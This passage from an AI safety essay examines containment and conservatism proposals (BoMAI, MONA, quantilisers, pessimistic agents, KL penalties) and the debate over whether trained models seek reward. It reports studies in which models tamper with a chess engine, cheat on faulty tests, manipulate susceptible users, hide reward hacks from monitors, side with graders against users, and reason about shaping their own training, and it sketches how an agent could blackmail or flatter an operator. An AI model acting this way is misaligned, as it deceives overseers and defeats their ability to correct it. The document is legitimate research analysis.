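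The theorem also doesn't establish how soon BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Making the memory penalty harsher reduces the starting weight of the true model, which weakens the bound on how much exploring the mentor has to do.

### The operator inside the room

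None of this protects the operator from manipulation. During an episode she is part of BoMAI's environment, and BoMAI can gain from influencing her beliefs just as AIXI can. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, and that its answers will be correct only to the extent that she can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the errors and adjust the procedure. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against BoMAI's last proposal. BoMAI would have no reason to defend the proposal, since it would already have collected the reward for it.

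That works if someone finds the errors before anyone relies on the answer. A persuasive but faulty design for a dam could kill many people even though the dam would have no effect on BoMAI's reward.

The BoMAI paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call the damage off. The paper gives two replies. The first is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, so she can defeat any threat by doing nothing after she leaves. The second is that a global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat it could make. The first reply is a good one if she remembers it under pressure. But BoMAI could bluff by claiming that she had already carried the source of the harm out of the room last week, and the bluff would only need her to believe it.

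The paper puts a time limit on episodes just to make sure that they end, but the length of an episode also affects which kinds of manipulation pay. The blackmail in the warehouse needed ten days of preparation and was worthwhile only beyond 50 days, so an agent with shorter episodes would never start it. In the sealed room, suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step, making a threat takes one step with no reward, and a successful threat brings a reward of 1 on every later step. If the operator shrugs off a failed threat and carries on as before, a threat with probability $p$ of success is worth making when

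$$p\,(n-1) > 4$$

where $n$ is the number of steps left. With five steps or fewer it never is. With ten steps the chance of success has to exceed 44 per cent, and with a hundred only about 4 per cent. If she instead opens the door as soon as BoMAI threatens her, it needs a chance of more than 80 per cent however long the episode is. A firm rule about the door therefore protects her better than a short episode does, provided she recognises the threat.

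Myopia keeps the agent from preparing manipulation over several episodes, but the agent can still use any manipulation that is already easy. Flattery, for example, needs no preparation. If a flattering answer earns a reward of 0.9 and a frank one 0.8, a reward-maximising agent will flatter even in an episode of one step. BoMAI also remembers earlier episodes. It has no reason to spend one episode studying the operator for the sake of the next, but it will use whatever it has happened to learn about her.

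Cohen and colleagues suggest two variants to get correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. In the first, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the second, the operator reads BoMAI's text and states how likely she thinks some event is. If she gives it probability $c$, BoMAI scores $\ln c$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-c)$ if it doesn't. For $c = 0.9$, those scores are −0.11 and −2.3, so BoMAI does best by leaving her well informed. This variant still needs the room, because outside it the agent would have an incentive to replace her with a better forecaster.

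BoMAI could answer questions or propose research, but it couldn't run a warehouse. It can't look anything up or try anything out during an episode, and people would have to divide long projects into sessions short enough for an operator to sit through. Like AIXI, it needs far more computation than any real machine could provide.

### Myopia without a room

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) applies a short horizon to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the later rewards it leads to. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action with the highest immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on where the action is likely to lead, not on how things actually turned out, because feedback from real outcomes could bring reward hacking back.

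In the warehouse, searching the overseer's mail brings a reward only later, when the blackmail succeeds. Ordinary training would eventually reinforce the search. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer approved of the search itself, so she wouldn't need to foresee the blackmail.

The overseer won't reward good plans that she doesn't understand. An agent with a one-step horizon could play chess well if a grandmaster approved each move, but it would have no incentive to make a move whose point the grandmaster couldn't see. *MONA* suggests that a chain of steps tends to be harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because each step can depend on what happened after the last one, but that a very long or consequential single step is also very hard to evaluate. The method also doesn't stop the agent from flattering its judge within one step.

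### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also plan far ahead if it avoids doing anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that lists its hypotheses from the most probable down, and stops when the list covers a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of these hypotheses:

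$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_\nu^\pi$$

On its own, such an agent would hardly try anything, so it can hand a decision to a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the value of following the mentor if both were true. The mentor decides if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0.

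Their safety theorem shows that if something has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make it happen. The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. For every event that the agent's hypotheses can detect, one hypothesis matches the true world until the event occurs and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. Nothing can count against this hypothesis until the event has happened. The pessimistic agent only has to keep considering these hypotheses, so nobody has to define the events that people fear, as the designer of a dogmatic prior would.

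The list may have to be very long. If the hypothesis in which the first threat is punished starts with a weight of $w$, the probability that the agent makes that threat is at most $(1-\beta)/w$. To keep it below 1 per cent when $w$ is one in a million, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.99999999. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by eliminating many competing hypotheses.

Precedent protects better against threats than against flattery. Designers could find a mentor who never threatens anyone, but probably not one who never flatters. Once the mentor has flattered the operator, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

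Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a pessimist wouldn't seize control of its reward. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, that reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and that reward depends on what someone types at a certain keyboard. AIXI would try to find out which is true. The pessimist judges seizing the keyboard by the less favourable hypothesis, which predicts very little reward, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter advise readers to take the worrying conclusion about AIXI more seriously than the reassuring one about the pessimist.

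The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. For complicated tasks, the only support Cohen and Hutter offer is that people often overlook patterns that their own evidence makes 99 per cent certain. The agent gives up any gain that requires doing something unprecedented, unless the mentor does it first. The theorems don't establish how long the mentor will have to be available.

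### Choosing at random from the better human actions

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a limit on optimisation that doesn't require a worst case. Her quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Armstrong similarly suggested choosing at random among acceptable worlds.

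A quantiliser that uses the top fraction $q$ of actions makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the person. Using the top 10 per cent therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of letting the person act, and using the top 1 per cent causes at most a hundred times as much. If people would resort to blackmail in one decision out of a million, the quantiliser using the top 1 per cent would do so in at most one out of 10,000.

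Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides performance into the reward $U$ that the agent can measure and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and costs at most $k$ on average when people act, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

where the average of $U$ is over the actions that the quantiliser chooses among. Suppose people score 0.8 on average, with a hidden cost of 0.01. Copying them guarantees 0.79. If the best tenth of their actions score 0.95, a quantiliser that uses those guarantees 0.85. If the best hundredth score 0.98, the guarantee drops to −0.02, because the hidden cost could now be a hundred times as large. Stronger optimisation helps only up to a point.

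The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Large hidden benefits from some human actions could then offset large hidden harms from others, and the quantiliser might keep only the harmful actions. Carey shows that plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee in that case.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. An ordinary optimiser exploited the reward in all three: it kept a car on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finishing line, made a one-legged robot fall forwards instead of hopping, and trapped a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilisers did better than the optimiser on every task. The strictest quantiliser, with $q$ at 0.01, also clearly beat imitation of the human players on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and the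 pinball game. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game. Carey points out that this guarantee applies to the exact distribution, while the programs had to learn an approximation from a limited number of recorded games.

MIRI reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition can defeat the limit. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and a person would take the harmful option at each step one time in ten. She would carry out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. If the harmful option always has the highest expected utility, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent at each step carries out the plan every time. Designers can apply the limit to whole plans instead, but then the agent can be at most ten times as likely as a person to carry out a good ten-step plan. Quantilisers also depend heavily on the starting distribution. If that includes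 a lot of flattery, the top 10 per cent may too.

### Staying close to an imitator

A system that only imitates people doesn't choose actions to earn reward, so it manipulates its overseers only as far as the people it copies would. But it also performs little better than they do. Developers of language models therefore first train a model to predict human text, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original model.

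The penalty usually depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer could expect to gather that the actions came from the new agent and not the original model. An agent that always does something the original model would do once in 22,000 times has a divergence of about 10 nats (the natural logarithm of 22,000). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the original model is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs every hypothesis about the behaviour of the people it learned from.

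The proof uses the same device as the precedent theorem, but here the result works against the designers. For each hypothesis about a person's conduct, it constructs a twin that predicts the same conduct until some unprecedented event and reward-maximising behaviour from then on. The twin's program has to include descriptions of the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If these add $\Delta$ bits, the twin's weight is roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, and nothing the person does before the event can reduce that ratio.

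The agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to nearly optimal behaviour, which adds only about $\Delta$ bits in total to its divergence from the imitator. If that total were 100 bits and the agent then took a million actions, the divergence would average only 0.0001 bits per action. The people the imitator learned from might never have behaved this way, but its predictions of what they would have done are uncertain in a situation nobody has seen. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

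They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was higher the more positive the student's replies sounded. One version limited the agent's divergence from Mixtral to 10 nats per conversation, and another limited it to 20. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a steady reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the silence was established, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With the 10-nat limit, the agent fell silent less often. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

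The result supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use an imitator's tolerance for simple patterns to do something people almost never do, while staying within a limit that looks strict. It doesn't show that the best policies for earning reward are simple in general, and Cohen and colleagues say the models were too weak to produce the failure they predict. The behaviour observed, a teacher staying silent, is also much less worrying than a teacher manipulating the student.

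Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to that action, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 90 per cent probability to the overseer's assistant sending an honest report and 10 per cent to his sending a threat, while another assigns 100 per cent to the report. The imitator sends the report 90 per cent of the time, never sends the threat, and asks for help the other 10 per cent of the time. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, an agent with finite divergence from this imitator never does anything that the person would never do.

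Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. It would also have to ask for help often at first. The theorem guarantees only that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, which would allow about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues expect the resulting agent to be somewhat better than people at many tasks, but say that keeping it from radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses them.

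### A predictor without goals

In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and others proposed leaving out the agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect uncertainty. In terms of Hutter's equation, this keeps something like the Bayes mixture and removes the search for the action with the highest reward.

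A Scientist AI should report what it thinks is true without considering the effects of its answer, unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which blinds itself with the delusion box. This is harder if people act on the answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a system rewarded in training for accurate forecasts could come to favour those that make themselves true. Designers can reduce the risk by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

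People could also turn the predictor back into an agent by asking it which message would get the most reward from an overseer and then sending that message, which would rebuild AIXI's search around the predictor. The proposal includes a safer use of the predictor as a guardrail, which estimates how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. An agent that searches hard enough for actions the guardrail permits may find the ones it misjudges, just as a search for worlds that pass inspection finds worlds that only look good. Without an agent to guard, a Scientist AI could speed up research and warn of dangers, but people would have to do everything else themselves.

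## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward as AIXI does

Most of the safeguards in the last two sections assume an agent that would otherwise try to get as much reward as it can. AIXI is such an agent by definition, but developers don't write its equation into a language model or a game-playing network. They adjust the network until it behaves in ways that earn reward. The trained network may pursue reward, it may pursue something that accompanied reward in training, or it may only have acquired habits that earned reward in the past.

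### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents optimise. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that developers also use on language models. A network with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in situation $s$. When the network has acted and a reward $R$ arrives, the simplest of these methods changes the numbers by

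$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. A large reward therefore makes the network much more likely to act that way again in similar situations. But the reward is only a multiplier in a formula outside the network, so the network doesn't have to receive, predict or represent it, whereas AIXI receives every reward as part of its percept.

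Turner thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment probably concern rubbish and bins, so those become stronger. Later the robot may learn what the button does, but Turner thinks this gives it no reason to press the button. It would judge that plan by what it already cares about, tidying, and it could foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a robot that leaves rubbish lying around. Turner expects ordinary training to produce this kind of reasoning, which Schmidhuber wanted to build into his self-rewriting agents.

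The robot also has to press the button before training can strengthen pressing. Suppose pressing would earn a reward of 1 and tidying earns 0.8, but the robot presses the button only once in a million actions. Over 10,000 training actions, it has about a 1 per cent chance of ever pressing it. The theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the most rewarding behaviour assume that it tries everything, and Turner points out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. But a robot that bumps into the button early in training will press it more often afterwards, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing would do to it.

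Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but people mostly pursue other things. Training also selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, wanting red objects earns it as much reward in training as wanting reward does. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the box and the camera. Cohen expects the agent to investigate the ambiguity, while Turner expects it to settle on something like red objects without investigating.

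Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward, but he does not think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

### Doing well in an unfamiliar game

Cohen replied in his essay for the Future Fund prize. He grants that an agent that only tries to win at chess can collect as much reward as one that tries to collect reward. His counterexample is an agent that plays a series of new video games, with 50 attempts at each. It starts each game without knowing what scores points, so to do well it has to try things, watch the reward, form hypotheses about what produces it and act on the best one. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. He argues that an agent that had found this strategy effective in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find it effective there too.

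His opponents answered that people learn new games without any such aim. They start with expectations about what counts as success and revise them for each game. Cohen thinks this is the same strategy, since success in these games is whatever the reward measures. He also thinks the deeper motive doesn't matter, because a player that seeks points out of competitiveness or an odd fondness for them would still test hypotheses about where points come from.

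One commenter on the essay thought the answer depends entirely on the agent's motive. A monk may realise that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he wants. He has generated the hypothesis but doesn't act on it. Cohen would say that the monk is a poor reward maximiser, and that his own argument is about agents that maximise reward well. That is a fair answer, but the disagreement is then about whether training produces agents that do so across a wide range of situations, or agents more like the monk that do well only where they have practised.

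Cohen's argument is strong for an agent that sees its reward while it acts and has to learn from it. Language models are usually in a different position. In training, the reward arrives after the answer and changes the network's weights, and once the model is in use there is often no reward. However, models that write software see something close to a reward, such as test results, and can keep trying until the tests pass. The video game also shows only that the agent would pursue the score. Whether it would tamper with the memory that stores the score depends on the rest of Cohen's six assumptions.

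### Whether people are a fair comparison

Turner cites human beings, who learn partly from reward, as evidence for his view. Most people know that drugs stimulate the brain's reward system, yet few organise their lives around stimulating it. People come to care about friends or dogs long before they hear that the brain has such a system. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that most value it a little.

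Cohen considers the comparison misleading because people aren't pure reinforcement learners. Infants do things that nobody has rewarded them for, and adolescents feel attracted to others before any romantic experience could have taught them to. If some goals are genetically built into the brain, people have no reason to give those goals up for reward. He also suspects that people evolved instincts against shortcuts to pleasure, such as the feeling that chewing food and spitting it out is disgusting and pointless.

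The commenter who gave the example of the monk also objected that Cohen had misdescribed the theory he was criticizing. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope do include innate reward circuits in their theory, and they think the brain also learns by predicting its sensory input. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is whether genes determine only what people find rewarding or also, more directly, what they want.

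Language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either, since they learn to predict human text before they earn any reward. By Cohen's reasoning about people, this could give them goals that reward didn't produce. But they also learn from that text what reward is, and it includes many stories about machines that pursue it. Turner had argued that an agent early in its training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In 2025, he acknowledged he had overlooked that a language model has such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

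### What each side predicts

Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a system, given clear choices between getting reward without completing a task and completing the task without reward, chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across many kinds of task, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system would have to learn both behaviours from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

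He doesn't count a program that passes a test by producing the expected answers without doing the work, because it has found an unintended solution but left the reward mechanism alone. Researchers call both this and tampering with the reward mechanism "reward hacking", so reports of one often look like evidence about the other.

Cohen predicts that agents able to plan far ahead will look for the source of their reward, but seize it only once they are too strong for anyone to switch them off. Today's systems rarely tamper with their reward, which is therefore consistent both with this prediction and with the view that training has only given them habits. Before systems become that strong, the two views could be distinguished by what happens when a system's beliefs about what earns reward change. An agent that pursues reward changes its behaviour immediately, while a habit lasts until training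 removes it.

### Tampering and manipulation in 2024

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first through flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, and it did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, since the model nearly always left the code alone even though it was easy to edit. The few exceptions are still interesting because nobody had trained the model to edit that code. The model may have been starting to pursue reward, or a habit of cheating may have spread to a new kind of task.

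In another experiment that year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

AIXI would do much the same, but Turner's account can also explain the result. Manipulative replies to susceptible users earned approval, so training made such replies more likely in conversations with such users. The models didn't have to predict that manipulation would earn approval. Turner's argument therefore doesn't show that people who reward an AI system are safe, because a network that doesn't pursue reward can still learn to manipulate them if they reward manipulation. However, training can strengthen only what the model has already tried, whereas AIXI would try a new form of manipulation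 if it predicted success.

### Cheating in games and in teams

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told language models to beat a chess engine that was far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and interfered with the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to do so in 36 per cent of 123 runs. The models received no reward during these runs. They had been told to win, so they may have been pursuing that goal, or following a habit from training in which only the result counted.

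*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied the circumstances more systematically, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The agent could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or break its instructions by cheating.

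In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the record had marked the result as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of agents who had seen only honest work. Among agents with no earlier work to look at, 30 out of 68 cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 out of 68 without that sentence.

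These agents were responding to information about what the system accepts, as an agent that pursued acceptance would. They weren't learning from reward, because the networks' weights stayed fixed throughout. Vaid suggests that the label may instead act as permission, by showing what the team tolerates, or that the record may just supply a method that works.

Some of the results are hard to explain by the pursuit of acceptance alone. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway. They had little reason to expect acceptance, so imitation probably played a part. Another experiment included a note acknowledging that the test was faulty. The note didn't change which programs would pass, but one model's cheating rate fell from 86 to 44 per cent. Another model's rate fell only from 95 to 81 per cent, perhaps because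 passing influenced it more, or the reason for the rule influenced it less.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. When the new problem came with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect depended on seeing the whole conversation. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

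One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. These models evidently don't all have the same aim, whereas AIXI's aim stays the same whatever it experiences.

### What models write about their graders

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes mentions reward. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of such reasoning in checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved during training. The checkpoints came from a stage meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

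Metagaming became more common as this stage went on, in tests of both capability and behaviour. The share of behaviour tests in which the model wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Later checkpoints also searched more often for a grader they assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

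More reasoning about reward didn't always mean more misconduct. In a test where the model could give a safety board different answers from those it gave in private, its rate of misconduct was high throughout and ended close to where it started. The researchers couldn't tell from the written reasoning why the model misbehaved.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. But in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Even the improvement in the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or may have stopped writing some of its reasons down.

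A small training run at Google, not part of any released model, shows that the second is possible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

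An agent that wanted reward would hide its hacks under such a penalty, but so would a network that wanted nothing and had been trained to avoid certain words. The result therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts. It does mean that a model's silence about reward is only weak evidence that it doesn't pursue reward. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

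A model's mentions of reward are also ambiguous. Turner notes that when a model writes about getting a high reward, it may only mean doing well, may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, or may want reward as a means to something else.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to test a model's motives without relying on what it writes. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

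The difference between the two copies measures how far the grader's supposed wishes control the model:

$$\Delta = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards finishing}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that always sides with the grader has a $\Delta$ of 1, and one that always sides with the leadership has a $\Delta$ of −1. A model that always keeps promises, or always breaks them, has a $\Delta$ of 0. AIXI would score 1 if it had these beliefs and nothing else affected its reward.

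An early checkpoint of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first condition and 24 per cent in the second, so its $\Delta$ was 0.16. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a $\Delta$ of 0.78. A fixed habit can't explain the late checkpoint's results, because it had been breaking its promises at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents and mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

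The same trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in a program. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not simply more obedient to everyone.

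These results count against the view Turner held in 2022, and they fit his later concession that training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. But they don't meet his test, because breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. Some transcripts come closer. In one, the user asked for an odd number, the model could see that a grader rewarded even ones, and it ignored the user. But Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

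The checkpoints also had no safety training and differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The measure counts a model as reward-seeking even if it follows the grader only to protect some other goal. The motive would make no difference to Cohen, as long as the model works out what brings reward and acts on it, but it matters to Turner, whose claim is about what a system primarily wants.

Models that recognise they are being tested can also distort the result. One model saw the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. If it did so because it thought the real graders would reward siding with the user, it was pursuing reward while appearing not to.

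### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Several studies from 2025 found that models rewarded during training for cheating on tests also misbehaved more in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues think this happens because such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. They tested this on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. After it was trained to cheat, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

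This supports the view that trained models pursue reward, because the training had rewarded particular cheats and the model became more responsive to graders in general. But other results suggest that reward alone doesn't decide what a model learns. Inoculation prompting is a technique in which developers tell the model during training that behaviour they would otherwise forbid is acceptable. The model can earn the same reward for the same cheating, yet its wider misconduct decreases, though it doesn't always disappear. If reward alone determined what the model came to want, the instruction should make no difference. On Turner's account, the instruction should matter because reward strengthens whichever thoughts are present, and a model that cheats with permission has different thoughts from one that cheats in defiance of its instructions.

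In OpenAI's study of o3, successful reward hacking remained very rare during the part of training it examined. The researchers also ran some of the tests that had revealed wider misconduct in the 2025 work, and found no such misconduct. The model still wrote more and more about graders. So a model can reason more about reward without much successful cheating and without becoming generally malicious.

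### Models that think about their own training

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how training on its present actions might change later models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could make such misconduct more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing ordinary tests that hadn't mentioned training or future models. Neither the pursuit of reward nor simple habit explains the behaviour well.

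AIXI would never reason like this to protect its values, because nothing that happens to it can change what it maximises. It would care whether an action was reinforced only if that affected its later reward. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. Pope had raised a similar possibility in 2022, that an agent might want to control its reward button to prevent changes to its values, even if it had no interest in reward for its own sake.

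OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model asked for a negative reward or for its output to be excluded from training. An agent that only wanted reward would be unlikely to ask for less of it unless it expected the grader to reward the request. In other examples, the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

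Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of earlier reasoning about graders and reward. If they are right, the pursuit of reward may be a stage that some models pass through. A model that has learned to predict its grader already knows much of what it needs to protect other goals from training. That could be good if the goals are good, but a model with bad goals could also use this knowledge to behave well during training so that its goals survive. Its overseers would see the same good behaviour in both cases.

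### What would separate the accounts

In the most informative experiment, researchers would train a model in the ordinary way, then use documents to convince it that some action it had never practised brings full reward, accomplishes nothing and will go unpunished. They would then have it choose between that action and finishing a task for no reward.

| What the model faces | If it pursues reward | If it follows a habit | If it has another goal |
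|---|---|---|---|
| New information that graders reward the opposite behaviour | Switches at once | Carries on until retrained | Switches only if that serves the goal |
| A way of getting reward that it has never practised | Uses it if it expects to gain | Usually ignores it | Uses it only if that serves the goal |
| Training that would change what it wants | Accepts it if the reward is higher | Doesn't react | May resist |

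The belief that the action will go unpunished matters because of Cohen's prediction about weak agents. If a model leaves its reward alone when it thinks taking it could get it switched off, it may be prudent or have no interest in reward. If it still prefers the task when it thinks it could take the reward safely, Cohen's account becomes much harder to defend for that model. If it reliably takes the reward across many kinds of task, including by interfering with the signal, Turner has lost his bet. Researchers would also need evidence that the model believed the documents and didn't suspect a test.

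The late o3 checkpoint largely behaved as the first row predicts for the pursuit of reward, and GLM-5.3 has shown reasoning that fits the last column of the third row. The second row may matter most to overseers. If a model flatters them out of habit, they can collect examples of the flattery and train it away. A model that pursued reward would also stop the flattery they penalised, but it would then look for another way to influence them that they hadn't thought of.

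## Whether understanding human ethics would make such an agent ethical

An agent that looks for new ways to influence its overseers has to understand them, including what they consider right and wrong. Some philosophers and AI researchers hope that an agent that understood this well enough would not abuse the knowledge. People who become convinced that an action is cruel are usually reluctant to do it. Whether AIXI would have any such reluctance depends on where it comes from in people.

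### Predicting what people will condemn

An overseer's moral judgements are part of her behaviour, so AIXI learns to predict them just as it learns to predict what she notices. With enough observations, it could predict better than any person could what she would think of a case she has never considered, and which argument would change her mind.

Two AIXI agents could understand a panel of human judges equally well and still do opposite things. For example, the panel might judge everything both agents do, with the first agent's reward being the share of the panel that approves and the second's the share that disapproves. After watching the panel for years, both agents predict that 95 per cent would approve of returning a lost wallet and 10 per cent would approve of keeping it. The first agent expects a reward of 0.95 from returning the wallet and 0.10 from keeping it, so it returns the wallet.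 The second expects 0.05 from returning it and 0.90 from keeping it, so it keeps the wallet.

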